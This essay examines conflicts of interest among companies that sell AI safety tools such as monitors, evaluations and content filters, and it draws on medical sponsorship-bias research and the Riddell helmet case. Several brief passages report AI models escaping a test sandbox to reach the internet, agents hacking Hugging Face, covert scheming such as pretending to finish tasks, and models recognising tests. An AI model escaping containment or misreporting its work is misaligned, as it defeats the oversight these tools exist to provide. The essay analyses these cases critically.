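# Conflicts of interest when an AI safety tool is also a product: disclosure, limits and pledges to give up revenue

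## How a safety tool becomes a source of profit

An AI safety tool is a method, product or service that its makers offer as a way to reduce risk from AI systems. Examples include monitors that watch what an AI agent does, training methods that make a model less prone to deceive, interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings, and evaluations that test what a model can do or tends to do. Non-profit groups build some of these tools, and companies sell many others. When a company sells a tool, the people who know the tool best often have a conflict of interest, because they own part of the company or earn their living from it, and they usually produce the evidence that the tool works.

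### What a conflict of interest is

Medical ethics uses "conflict of interest" more narrowly than everyday speech, where the phrase is often an accusation. Medical journals began to take the problem seriously in the 1980s, as money from drug companies spread through research. The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose that a professional's work ought to serve, and the secondary interest is something else the professional may want. In Thompson's wording, as quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003), the primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of a study, and the secondary interest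 might be financial gain.

For an AI safety tool, the primary interest is that AI systems become safer and that claims about the tool are true. The secondary interest is whatever the maker gains if the tool succeeds. Besides money, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) lists professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and compare, though Thompson does not think it is more corrupting than the others.

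A conflict of interest is a situation that carries a risk, not an act of misconduct, so it exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and a researcher may want to earn money as long as the money does not outweigh the primary interest in her professional decisions. If it does, Thompson says, she has committed a different kind of offence, which may be negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter that builds on Thompson's work, also treats the finding of a conflict as a judgment about the situation and not the person in it.

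People who are told they have a conflict of interest often answer that money would never sway them. Thompson replies that outsiders cannot check this, that seriously trying to would intrude on many people's privacy, and that decision makers do not always know their own motives. Others ask critics to ignore the money and judge the results. Thompson replies that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This second reply fits AI safety closely, because the makers of several tools described below hope their tools will work on systems that nobody has built yet.

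Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence becomes more likely as the gain grows relative to a person's normal income or an institution's budget, as the relationship becomes longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and whether independent reviewers can check the decision.

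### How the money arrives

Equity, a share in the ownership of a company, pays its holders when the company's value rises, which can happen well before anyone knows how good the tool is. The value of Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in 2024, has risen quickly. *AI interpretability and model research tools*, from AI Engineer, describes its current product, Silico, as an agent that takes a research goal, plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, and returns results that the customer can inspect. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) listed the AI developer Anthropic among the investors in Goodfire's $50 million round. In February 2026 Goodfire announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report by The Information that an OpenAI executive later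 proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, but the two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

According to the same report, Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire, its first direct investment in another start-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that the investment reflected a belief that interpretability is among the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In November 2026 Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, where they will use Goodfire's platform to look for unexpected behaviour in training runs. On Thompson's measure Anthropic's stake is a mild conflict, since $1 million is a small sum for a company its size. Goodfire's shareholders have a much larger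 interest, because a striking discovery at OpenAI would also advertise the platform.

A patent is another source of profit. It lets its owner stop others from using an invention for some years, or charge them a licence fee to use it, without having to run a business. Income grows with each firm that adopts the method, so the patent holder gains when it becomes standard practice. Thompson uses the example of a patent holder to show why a flat ban can do harm. The scientist who discovered a promising treatment and holds its patent may be the only person able to design a valid trial of it. The inventor of a monitor or a training method could easily be in the same position.

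Fees tie the maker of a safety tool to particular clients. Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests AI models before release. It gives them tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, in a sandbox, a software environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* lists Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as its customers and puts its staff at 50. Between July and September 2026, these customers disclosed, one after another, that their models had reached the internet from Irregular's environment. Irregular accepted part of the responsibility and attributed the access to a wrong network setting on its side combined with a particular set-up in its customers' software.

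In August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other client, citing its ongoing investigation (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). An unfinished investigation and a duty of confidentiality to clients are both ordinary reasons for silence. A company with 50 employees and a few very large customers also has a financial reason not to embarrass them. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision, which is the difficulty Thompson describes.

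Gray Swan is in a related business. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research places it between red-teaming and computer security. Apollo tests AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find where its safeguards fail. Someone who sells this service has an interest in finding failures, since they justify the fee, but also in keeping a client who may not like the report.

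If a law obliges companies to monitor their AI agents, sellers of monitors gain customers who might otherwise have bought nothing. Those sellers then have a reason to support the law, and a stronger reason to want a definition of compliance that their own product meets. Hobbhahn describes the AI Underwriting Company as creating both standards and insurance for frontier AI risks. A company that does both stands to gain when regulators or large customers begin to insist on its standard, though this does not make the standard a bad one.

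Promises that aren't legally binding can also create this demand. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models from the inside, and said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro says political pressure forced OpenAI to act. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says nobody forced OpenAI to do anything, and that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. On either account, a public commitment created work for outside assessors.

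AI developers can also profit because a safer model can be a better product. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI tested with Apollo Research. The method teaches a model to read and reason about written rules against scheming before it acts. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI says the most common failures of this sort in deployed models are simple, such as pretending to have finished a task. A customer who pays for an AI agent to write software wants that problem fixed for purely commercial reasons, so OpenAI gains from the method without selling it separately.

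AI developers can also sell protection against cyberattacks. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defence tools just after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### The argument for selling safety

Hobbhahn argues that some of this commercial interest is useful. He published his essay alongside the announcement that Apollo Research would leave its non-profit sponsor and become a company. The company now builds products to monitor and control AI coding agents, so he has a stake in his argument. He mentions the announcement at the top of the essay.

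He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An "AGI safety product" makes a profit and meaningfully increases safety for such systems. He thinks five fields suit these products: evaluation tools, agent monitoring and control, interpretability, red-teaming, and computer security.

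Part of his case is that a company with paying customers sees far more failures of AI systems in real use than a research group could collect, and can test remedies at the same scale. He compares the field to solar power, which belonged in universities while it depended on scientific insight and in companies once it depended on manufacturing and adoption.

He also expects safety work to need a great deal of capital. As researchers automate test design, attacks on models and the monitoring of agents, computing becomes a main cost, and he estimates that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average. He expects the market for AI safety to be large, by analogy with IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market, though he says the share for AI safety could be much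 lower or much higher.

He argues that ordinary profit-seeking firms would fill even a profitable gap too late, because they respond to harm that customers have already suffered, and the worst risks from AI need a remedy before the first disaster.

This argument depends on what Hobbhahn calls a "load-bearing" claim, that what a company learns by making today's systems safer will carry over to much more capable ones. He expects those systems to grow out of current methods, so tools for running evaluations, or for securing the interfaces between an AI agent and other software, would need only modest changes. He also expects solutions to one problem to help with others. For example, access controls that keep out a human intruder also restrict a misaligned model. He says readers who think AI safety mainly requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject the whole argument.

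There is little evidence yet on whether he is right. He considers monitoring the most promising product but says nobody has verified that it transfers in practice. OpenAI's researchers warned that their models may have behaved better in an experiment on scheming partly because they had become better at recognising a test. If more capable models recognise tests more often, a tool's measured results could keep improving while its real effect shrank.

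Market feedback is also a weaker signal of safety than of demand. Investors valued Irregular at $450 million in September 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. A year later, after the run of incidents in its test environment, it was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, and Globes reported that the publicity had created a buzz around the company. Investors may have reasonably concluded that dangerous models need more testing. But the valuation rose after a failure of containment, so a founder who treated it as a measure of the company's safety work would have been misled.

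### Where the argument may fail

The first of two dangers that Hobbhahn himself names is that a company gets "pulled sideways". A firm that sells safety evaluations to AI developers may find that they will pay more for tests of raw capability, or for environments for training their models. A firm that builds safety monitors may find that customers want them for analysing performance. Or a firm may find that AI developers are too small a market and turn to business customers whose problems have little to do with catastrophic risk.

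The second danger is motivated reasoning, which he says he worries about in his own case. For almost every decision that trades safety for profit, someone can argue that profit now means more safety later. Selling capability tests might pay for more safety staff, and building monitors for ordinary faults might teach the company to build better monitors in general. Both arguments are sometimes true, but the founder who decides whether they hold in a given case gains by deciding that they do. Outside review does not help much here, because drift is a change in the direction of research, and Thompson observes that peer review checks the direction of a research programme less well than the results of particular projects.

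Drift can be hard to recognise, as Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic shows. They study models of DNA, partly to find new biological markers of disease. If interpretability methods carry over from one kind of model to another, the project pays for research that also serves AI safety. If they don't, it is a worthwhile medical business that takes up the time of scarce interpretability researchers. Applying Hobbhahn's test correctly therefore requires already knowing how much the methods carry over.

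One reply to Hobbhahn's essay raises a concern that applies even to a company that never drifts from its safety mission. The commenter, who was considering building safety monitors, feared that in practice they would be tools for making AI reliable enough for commercial use. Unreliability may be one of the things holding back deployment, and removing it would make AI development more profitable. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cares about safety only as far as it makes money could have had its capabilities team build the same product. Hobbhahn conceded that good monitors would probably make consumer applications more capable. But he thought they were unlikely to push the frontier forward, given the hundreds of employees already working on that full-time, and he judged the risk low and the benefits high. The commenter was not satisfied, because higher profits draw money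 into AI development whether or not monitors improve the models themselves. Hobbhahn's answer leaves this financial effect largely unaddressed.

The same commenter also saw a benefit in wide use, because the monitors could find reproducible examples of misalignment in realistic tasks, which researchers lack. But the examples might contain a customer's private code, so the company would have to find a way to share them.

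The post *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* collects several harsher objections that founders have faced. Critics told its author, a member of Coordinal Research (a group that works on automating safety research), that a company selling evaluations does work AI developers should do themselves, that its methods will not scale to superintelligence, and that it will "safety-wash" its clients by giving them a reputation for care. The charge of safety-washing bears most directly on conflicts of interest. If it is right, a client may be paying for the appearance of scrutiny, and a careless evaluator could be as useful to the client as a careful one while charging less.

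One commenter on the post claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good. When challenged, the commenter limited the claim to companies that build general-purpose frontier models, and added that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up AGI are probably beneficial. Other commenters approved of companies including Goodfire and Gray Swan. The narrower claim is a weak argument against a firm that only sells safety tools, unless that firm might go on to build frontier models.

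### Company form, recusal and divestment

Apollo Research and Goodfire are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. The similar-sounding "B Corp" label is a voluntary certification from a private body, not a legal form.

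Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can more easily justify a decision that costs money but serves the company's stated purpose. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay doubted that the form adds much, since managers of ordinary companies already justify such decisions as good for business in the long run, and thought that it makes raising money slightly harder. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to mind at the earliest funding stage, and that the same was probably true of one other company. The form does not reduce shareholders' financial interest, since they still gain when the share price rises. Directors must balance that interest against the company's purpose, but the duty does not specify how much weight safety receives.

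Other measures address the financial interest itself or the role of the person who holds it. One is recusal, which means withdrawing from a particular decision or study because of a financial interest. Recusal can be partial. In Thompson's example, a researcher with a patent on a drug may not lead the clinical trial but may still advise on the dose. The founder of a safety company can recuse herself from a study of her own product by letting outsiders design and run it. But she cannot easily recuse herself from deciding what the company builds next, which is where Hobbhahn expects the drift to occur.

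Divestment means selling or giving away the asset that creates the interest. It removes the prospect of gain from that asset, although a salary or a consulting contract may remain. But if a founder's shares carry the votes that keep the company to its purpose, selling them passes those votes to a buyer who may care only about the financial return.

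## How a financial interest can bend the evidence

Founders who keep their shares usually still test the product themselves. Their interest can affect the result even if they falsify nothing, because every study involves choices that honest researchers could make differently. Someone who wants a tool to succeed may unknowingly keep choosing the options that make it look better.

A company can even get favourable research without influencing any researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. Each scientist works honestly, but the funded ones can afford to do more studies.

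### Designing the study

Anyone testing a safety tool must choose which failures to test for, and a company that sells monitors will naturally choose the ones it designed them to catch. Commercial incentives may also influence what whole fields study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on pre-release work such as alignment and testing. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as misinformation or errors in medical and financial settings. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Outsiders also lack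 data on how AI products behave in use.

The seller also chooses what to compare the tool with. Many companies sell filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. An obvious alternative is to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a message is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia et al., 2025) found that general models with a very simple prompt consistently did better than five commercial filters. A seller that compared its filter only with rival filters would not discover this, even if every figure in its comparison were accurate.

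The people who build a tool often build the test for it too. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool for intercepting unsafe actions by AI agents, warns that such a test implicitly favours the tool's strengths. As precautions, its developers kept rules written for made-up test websites out of the product, added 630 scenarios from categories that their first test had left out, and published all the scenarios and labels. The labels are still their own, however, so these precautions work only if outsiders accept the invitation to challenge the labels.

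A test can also favour a product by accident. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen messages for harmful content or attacks on a model. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral had by far the highest detection rate, about 97%. This made the researchers suspicious, because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful test items. After they paraphrased those items, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. None of the researchers sold screening systems, so they had nothing to lose by questioning the result. A company whose own product had come top would have had less reason to look for an explanation.

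### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a monitor reads the records of an AI agent's runs. It catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. A customer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that depends on how common bad runs are. If p is the share of runs that are bad, true alarms make up 0.9p of all runs and false alarms make up 0.02(1 − p). The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

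0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

In the vendor's test set 5% of runs are bad. In the customer's daily use, 0.1% are. For every 100,000 runs, the monitor produces these results:

| | Vendor's test set | Customer's use |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Bad runs caught (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Good runs | 95,000 | 99,900 |
| Good runs wrongly flagged (2%) | 1,900 | 1,998 |
| All alarms | 6,400 | 2,088 |
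| Share of alarms that are right | 70.3% | 4.3% |

The monitor performs equally well in both columns. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all runs are good in both, but the customer has fifty times fewer bad runs to catch. The vendor can therefore truthfully report that about 70% of the alarms in its test were right, even though only about 4% are right for the customer. The vendor may have had a good reason to include so many bad runs, since at a rate of one in 1,000 it would need 100,000 runs to see 100 bad ones. Its claim misleads a buyer only if the vendor doesn't disclose that 5% of its test runs were bad, or if the buyer doesn't know how rare bad runs are in practice.

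Test sets can be much further from normal use than this. The *BELLS-O* set of user messages contains 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones. On that mix, more than 99% of this monitor's alarms would be correct. Waibl and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the mix. Even so, 300 harmless messages are too few to establish that false alarms are rare enough. A filter that flags none of them could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, about 11 of every 12 alarms from a filter with that rate and 90% detection would be false.

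The vendor also chooses the threshold at which its filter flags an output. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a common design in which a filter gives each output a risk score and flags those that score above a preset threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, so a vendor that reports only the detection rate can make that rate as high as it likes by accepting more false alarms. If the vendor picks the threshold after seeing the test results, the threshold will partly fit the quirks of that test, and the filter may do worse elsewhere.

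In *BELLS-O*, the commercial filter Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past a model's safeguards. In its default setting, it caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests that were disguised in similar ways. Its maker could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second. It could also dispute the second figure, because Waibl and colleagues chose to count disguised harmless requests as harmless, and some customers might want to block every disguised prompt. A seller that runs its own test makes that choice itself, and so decides what counts as a false alarm for its own product.

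### Publication and advice to lawmakers

The company decides which test results to publish. An AI developer can test a model before it adds safety measures, afterwards, or both. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticises companies for reporting results selectively from one stage or the other. Readers need both results to work out how much the safety measures achieve. Outside evaluators rarely supply the missing result, since they mostly test the version with the measures in place, possibly because developers don't give them the earlier one.

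People who sell AI safety tools may also advise lawmakers. Other AI companies have a stake in the outcome too, since they may gain if regulation is delayed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen authors on an AI policy article had ties to for-profit companies that they did not disclose there. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. Their call for more evidence before strong regulation may have been sound, but readers could not take the authors' interest into account.

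An accurate figure can mislead lawmakers. Suppose the vendor of a monitor tells a legislature that 70% of the monitor's alarms are right, based on a test where bad runs were more common than in real use. A lawmaker might conclude that companies could easily afford to have staff check every alarm. If only one run in 1,000 is bad in real use, staff would have to check about 23 alarms for each bad run they found.

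### The measured effect in medicine

Medical researchers can estimate the combined effect of such choices because most reports of clinical trials state who paid and many trials test similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, reviewed papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded from other sources. It is a review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

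Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so at this ratio. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). For harms, the risk ratio across four papers was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

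Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who relied on a standard quality checklist would therefore have missed the problem. According to a summary by TranspariMED (2017), Lundh and colleagues pointed to two explanations, the way sponsors frame questions and selective reporting of favourable results. The first fits their data better, since they did not find more selective reporting of outcomes in sponsored trials. But comparing outcomes within published trials can't reveal trials that a company never published.

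Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that are likely to work, so part of the difference in these figures may not be bias. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an industry bias exists. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked, low for overall conclusions and very low for harms. Another 19 papers compared the size of the reported benefits, but the results varied and the papers reported them too differently to combine.

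*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry funding drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the Cochrane finding that sponsors' conclusions can be more favourable than their data.

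More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which is correct but sounds much larger than a gap of 12 percentage points. The comparison included no trials without industry money.

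### The Riddell helmet

The American company Riddell launched a football helmet called the Revolution in 2002 and promoted it as a way to reduce concussions. It then paid concussion researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to study the helmet, and Riddell's head of research and development, Thad Ide, was a co-author of the resulting paper. *Examining concussion rates and return to play in high school football players* (2006) followed 2,141 players for three years. Of those who wore the Revolution, 5.3% had a concussion, compared with 7.6% of those in standard helmets. The paper described this as a 31% lower relative risk and a 2.3% lower absolute risk. If the helmet caused the whole difference, about 43 players would have had to wear it to prevent one concussion.

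The comparison was weak because players in the first group received new Revolution helmets, while the others wore whatever their schools already had. The neurosurgeon Robert Cantu called this a "serious, if not fatal, methodological flaw", because any helmet protects less well as it ages and the paper did not give the age of the old ones. Shankman (2013), in *NFL Helmet Manufacturer Warned On Concussion Risk*, also reports that a firm hired by Riddell told the company in 2000 that no helmet could prevent concussions. The firm's report became public only through a later lawsuit.

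Riddell advertised that players wearing its Revolution helmet were 31% less likely to suffer a concussion. According to Shankman, the medical center's press office had crossed out a sentence about significantly better protection in Riddell's draft press release and written "We can't say this." It had also asked Riddell to explain that the 31% was a relative risk. Riddell ignored both changes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, investigated whether the study supported the claim. In a letter closing the case, FTC staff concluded that the study did not prove a 31% reduction (FTC, 2013). The helmets were not randomly assigned, and the concussed players in the comparison group were younger, which might have made them more vulnerable. The published paper had acknowledged both limitations, and its lead author had told a reviewer that the analysis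 was "not conclusive". Riddell had also used the figure for its youth helmets, which the study had not tested. The FTC staff said they objected to the advertising, not the research.

They recommended no enforcement action, partly because Riddell had dropped the claim and partly because later laboratory tests suggested that the Revolution protected better than Riddell's older model, the VSR4. Virginia Tech's *New study finds differences in concussion risk between football helmets* (2014) later reported that, among 1,833 college players, the risk of concussion was 54% lower in the Revolution than in the VSR4. Riddell may have been right that its helmet was better, but it had no proof when it made the claim, and by 2008 it had sold more than two million of the helmets.

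Riddell's role was public when the study came out. Hoff (2006), in *Education Report Roundup*, called the study "manufacturer-funded" in his first sentence. But Senator Tom Udall complained to the FTC in 2011 that Riddell's marketing did not mention the funding or that one author was a Riddell employee, according to Udall's office. Readers of the journal and the education press could learn about the financial interest more easily than parents who saw the advertisements.

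### Leaderboards run by companies that sell training data

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) discuss Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere and which ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboard. Scale AI keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. But this also prevents outsiders from examining the questions, and Scale AI could gain by choosing ones that suit its customers. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the experts who write training data may prefer answers from a model that has learned to write like them.

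Bansal and Maini simulated this last possibility with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, that copy was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged.

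The researchers calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude from these verdicts. Both figures come from the same net difference of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals, so they are not separate measurements. The experiment shows that changing the judge can change the winner, but without a neutral third judge it can't show which judge was biased or by how much. It also used AI models as judges, where real leaderboards use people.

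Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the current SEAL rankings, so they are describing a risk rather than something they found Scale AI doing. Maini also has an interest of his own, since he works for DatologyAI, another company that curates training data.

### Independent tests of AI safety tools

No published study appears to measure sponsorship bias in AI safety research. Repeating the Cochrane analysis would require many studies of similar tools, some by sellers and some by outsiders, with clear statements of who paid. Related research addresses other questions. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Citation rates measure a paper's influence, not whether its results favoured the funder.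 *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that research with ties to companies leans towards certain topics.

Independent tests of particular products provide some indirect evidence. The widest gap between a seller's claim and an outside measurement involves a detector of AI-written text, which is only loosely a safety tool. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged in its complaint that Workado had not built the underlying model, and that the model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, not on the wide range of material Workado described. Workado settled the case.

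Filters for harmful content have also done worse on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 85.3% on the full test set but only 33.8% on new prompts not taken from public datasets. The filter may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones, or the new prompts may have been harder. In either case, a score on public prompts would have led a buyer to overestimate the filter.

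Mariaccia and colleagues judged in 2025 that none of the five commercial filters they tested was good enough for high-stakes use. The larger *BELLS-O* comparison a year later was more favourable to specialised products. For ordinary harmful content, the best of them matched the best general models, with detection rates of 93–96%, and specialised systems typically ran about five times faster. Two specialised detectors also did best against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Against jailbreaks, however, the typical specialised system wrongly flagged 50.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for the typical general model. A seller could report accurate results for only the task that suited its product.

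Waibl and colleagues did not check sellers' published figures one by one, so their results can't show how much sellers exaggerate. They describe a public ranking of 24 filters published in 2025 by Guardrails AI, which sells filters itself. Its own products came top in most categories. This could be because the test was biased or because the products were better, and an outsider would have to repeat the test on the same systems to find out which.

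## What a disclosure should say

A buyer who cannot repeat a seller's test can at least ask who ran it and what they stood to gain. A short disclosure often gives only part of this information. If an author states only that she works for a company, readers have to guess how much she would gain, which of her conclusions would make her money, and whether she designed the test or only wrote up the results.

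### The parts of a useful disclosure

A disclosure should identify everyone who holds an interest, whether an author, a relative, an employer or a funder. Leaving people out defeats the purpose, as in the AI policy article that omitted some authors' company ties.

A disclosure should also state the kind of interest and its size. A salaried employee usually keeps her job whether or not one study goes well, while a founder's shares may rise the day the study appears. Readers need some idea of the amount to apply Thompson's test of severity. Authors who prefer not to publish exact sums can give a range or a percentage.

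The authors also have to go through their own conclusions and mark the ones that would make them money if people believed them. A reader who has been told "We sell monitors" may not notice that a recommendation forty pages later would require every AI developer to buy one. Marking these claims also helps the authors, because it gives readers less reason to distrust the rest of the paper.

Readers also need to know what the people with a conflict of interest did in the study. Someone who chose which failures to test, which rival products to include and where to set the alarm threshold could have affected the result in many more ways than someone who only supplied a copy of the product.

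Finally, the authors should explain what they did about the conflict and what they could not fix. Having outsiders label the test data, for example, does not correct a poor choice of test cases.

Disclosure matters for arguments as well as experiments, even though readers can check an argument for themselves. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers with ties to AI companies, accepts that funding does not make a sound argument unsound. But it points out that a funded author may still neglect important questions, spend pages on weak objections and a few sentences on strong ones, or draw too strong a conclusion. Readers don't see these choices when they read the argument. This matters for AI safety companies because much of what they publish is policy advice.

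A complete disclosure can still fail if it appears only where customers are unlikely to look, as with Riddell's funding of the helmet study.

### What existing rules ask for

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* covers relationships and activities "directly or topically related" to a publication, and treats perceived conflicts as no less important than actual ones.

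The committee's original standard form covered financial arrangements from up to three years back, and those of spouses and children under 18, according to The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules*. It also covered political, religious and other non-financial ties that "a reasonable reader would want to know about". The committee replaced the form in 2021, but some journals kept using it. The committee does not monitor how journals apply its recommendations.

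The US Public Health Service, which funds medical research, sets a dollar threshold for a "significant financial interest" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018, Title 42, Part 50, Subpart F). A researcher has such an interest in a publicly traded company if her payments from it over the past twelve months and the current value of her shares in it together exceed $5,000. For example, $3,000 in consulting fees and $2,500 in shares would put her over the threshold. The holdings of her spouse and dependent children count too.

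Bradley University's guidance for researchers counts any equity in a company that is not publicly traded as an interest to disclose, whatever its value. This rule suits AI safety start-ups, because their shares have no market price and may change greatly in value from one year to the next. The timing of reports matters for the same reason. *Disclosure Thresholds*, a guide for researchers at the University of Oklahoma's health sciences campus (OUHSC), requires a report every year and another whenever a new relationship begins.

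In other respects the rule fits start-ups badly. Researchers report their interests to their institution, not directly to readers (Federal Register, 2011). That makes sense at a university with no stake in the product, but at a start-up the institution owns the product, so a founder would be reporting to herself. The rule also covers only research that the Public Health Service funds, so it doesn't apply to a company that tests its own monitor with its own money.

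Under both sets of rules, researchers report relationships. A list of relationships does not tell readers which conclusions would pay.

Disclosure rules also have to specify which relationships are too distant to matter. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter, signed by more than 150 people, that asks philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. The letter also asks for disclosure of close personal relationships with employees of the companies concerned, and for disclosures on work already published. The essay supports the basic requirement but considers both additions excessive. In a field as small as AI safety, a rule about personal relationships might apply to nearly everyone, and readers would learn little from a statement that every author had to make.

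The essay also argues that a career built on finding problems with AI can create a conflict of interest, just as money from AI companies can, because philosophers find it easier to publish criticism of AI than praise. The same could apply to a safety researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous. A dollar threshold would miss these conflicts, but they could be disclosed under ICMJE's approach, which also considers non-financial relationships.

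### A disclosure that names the profitable recommendations

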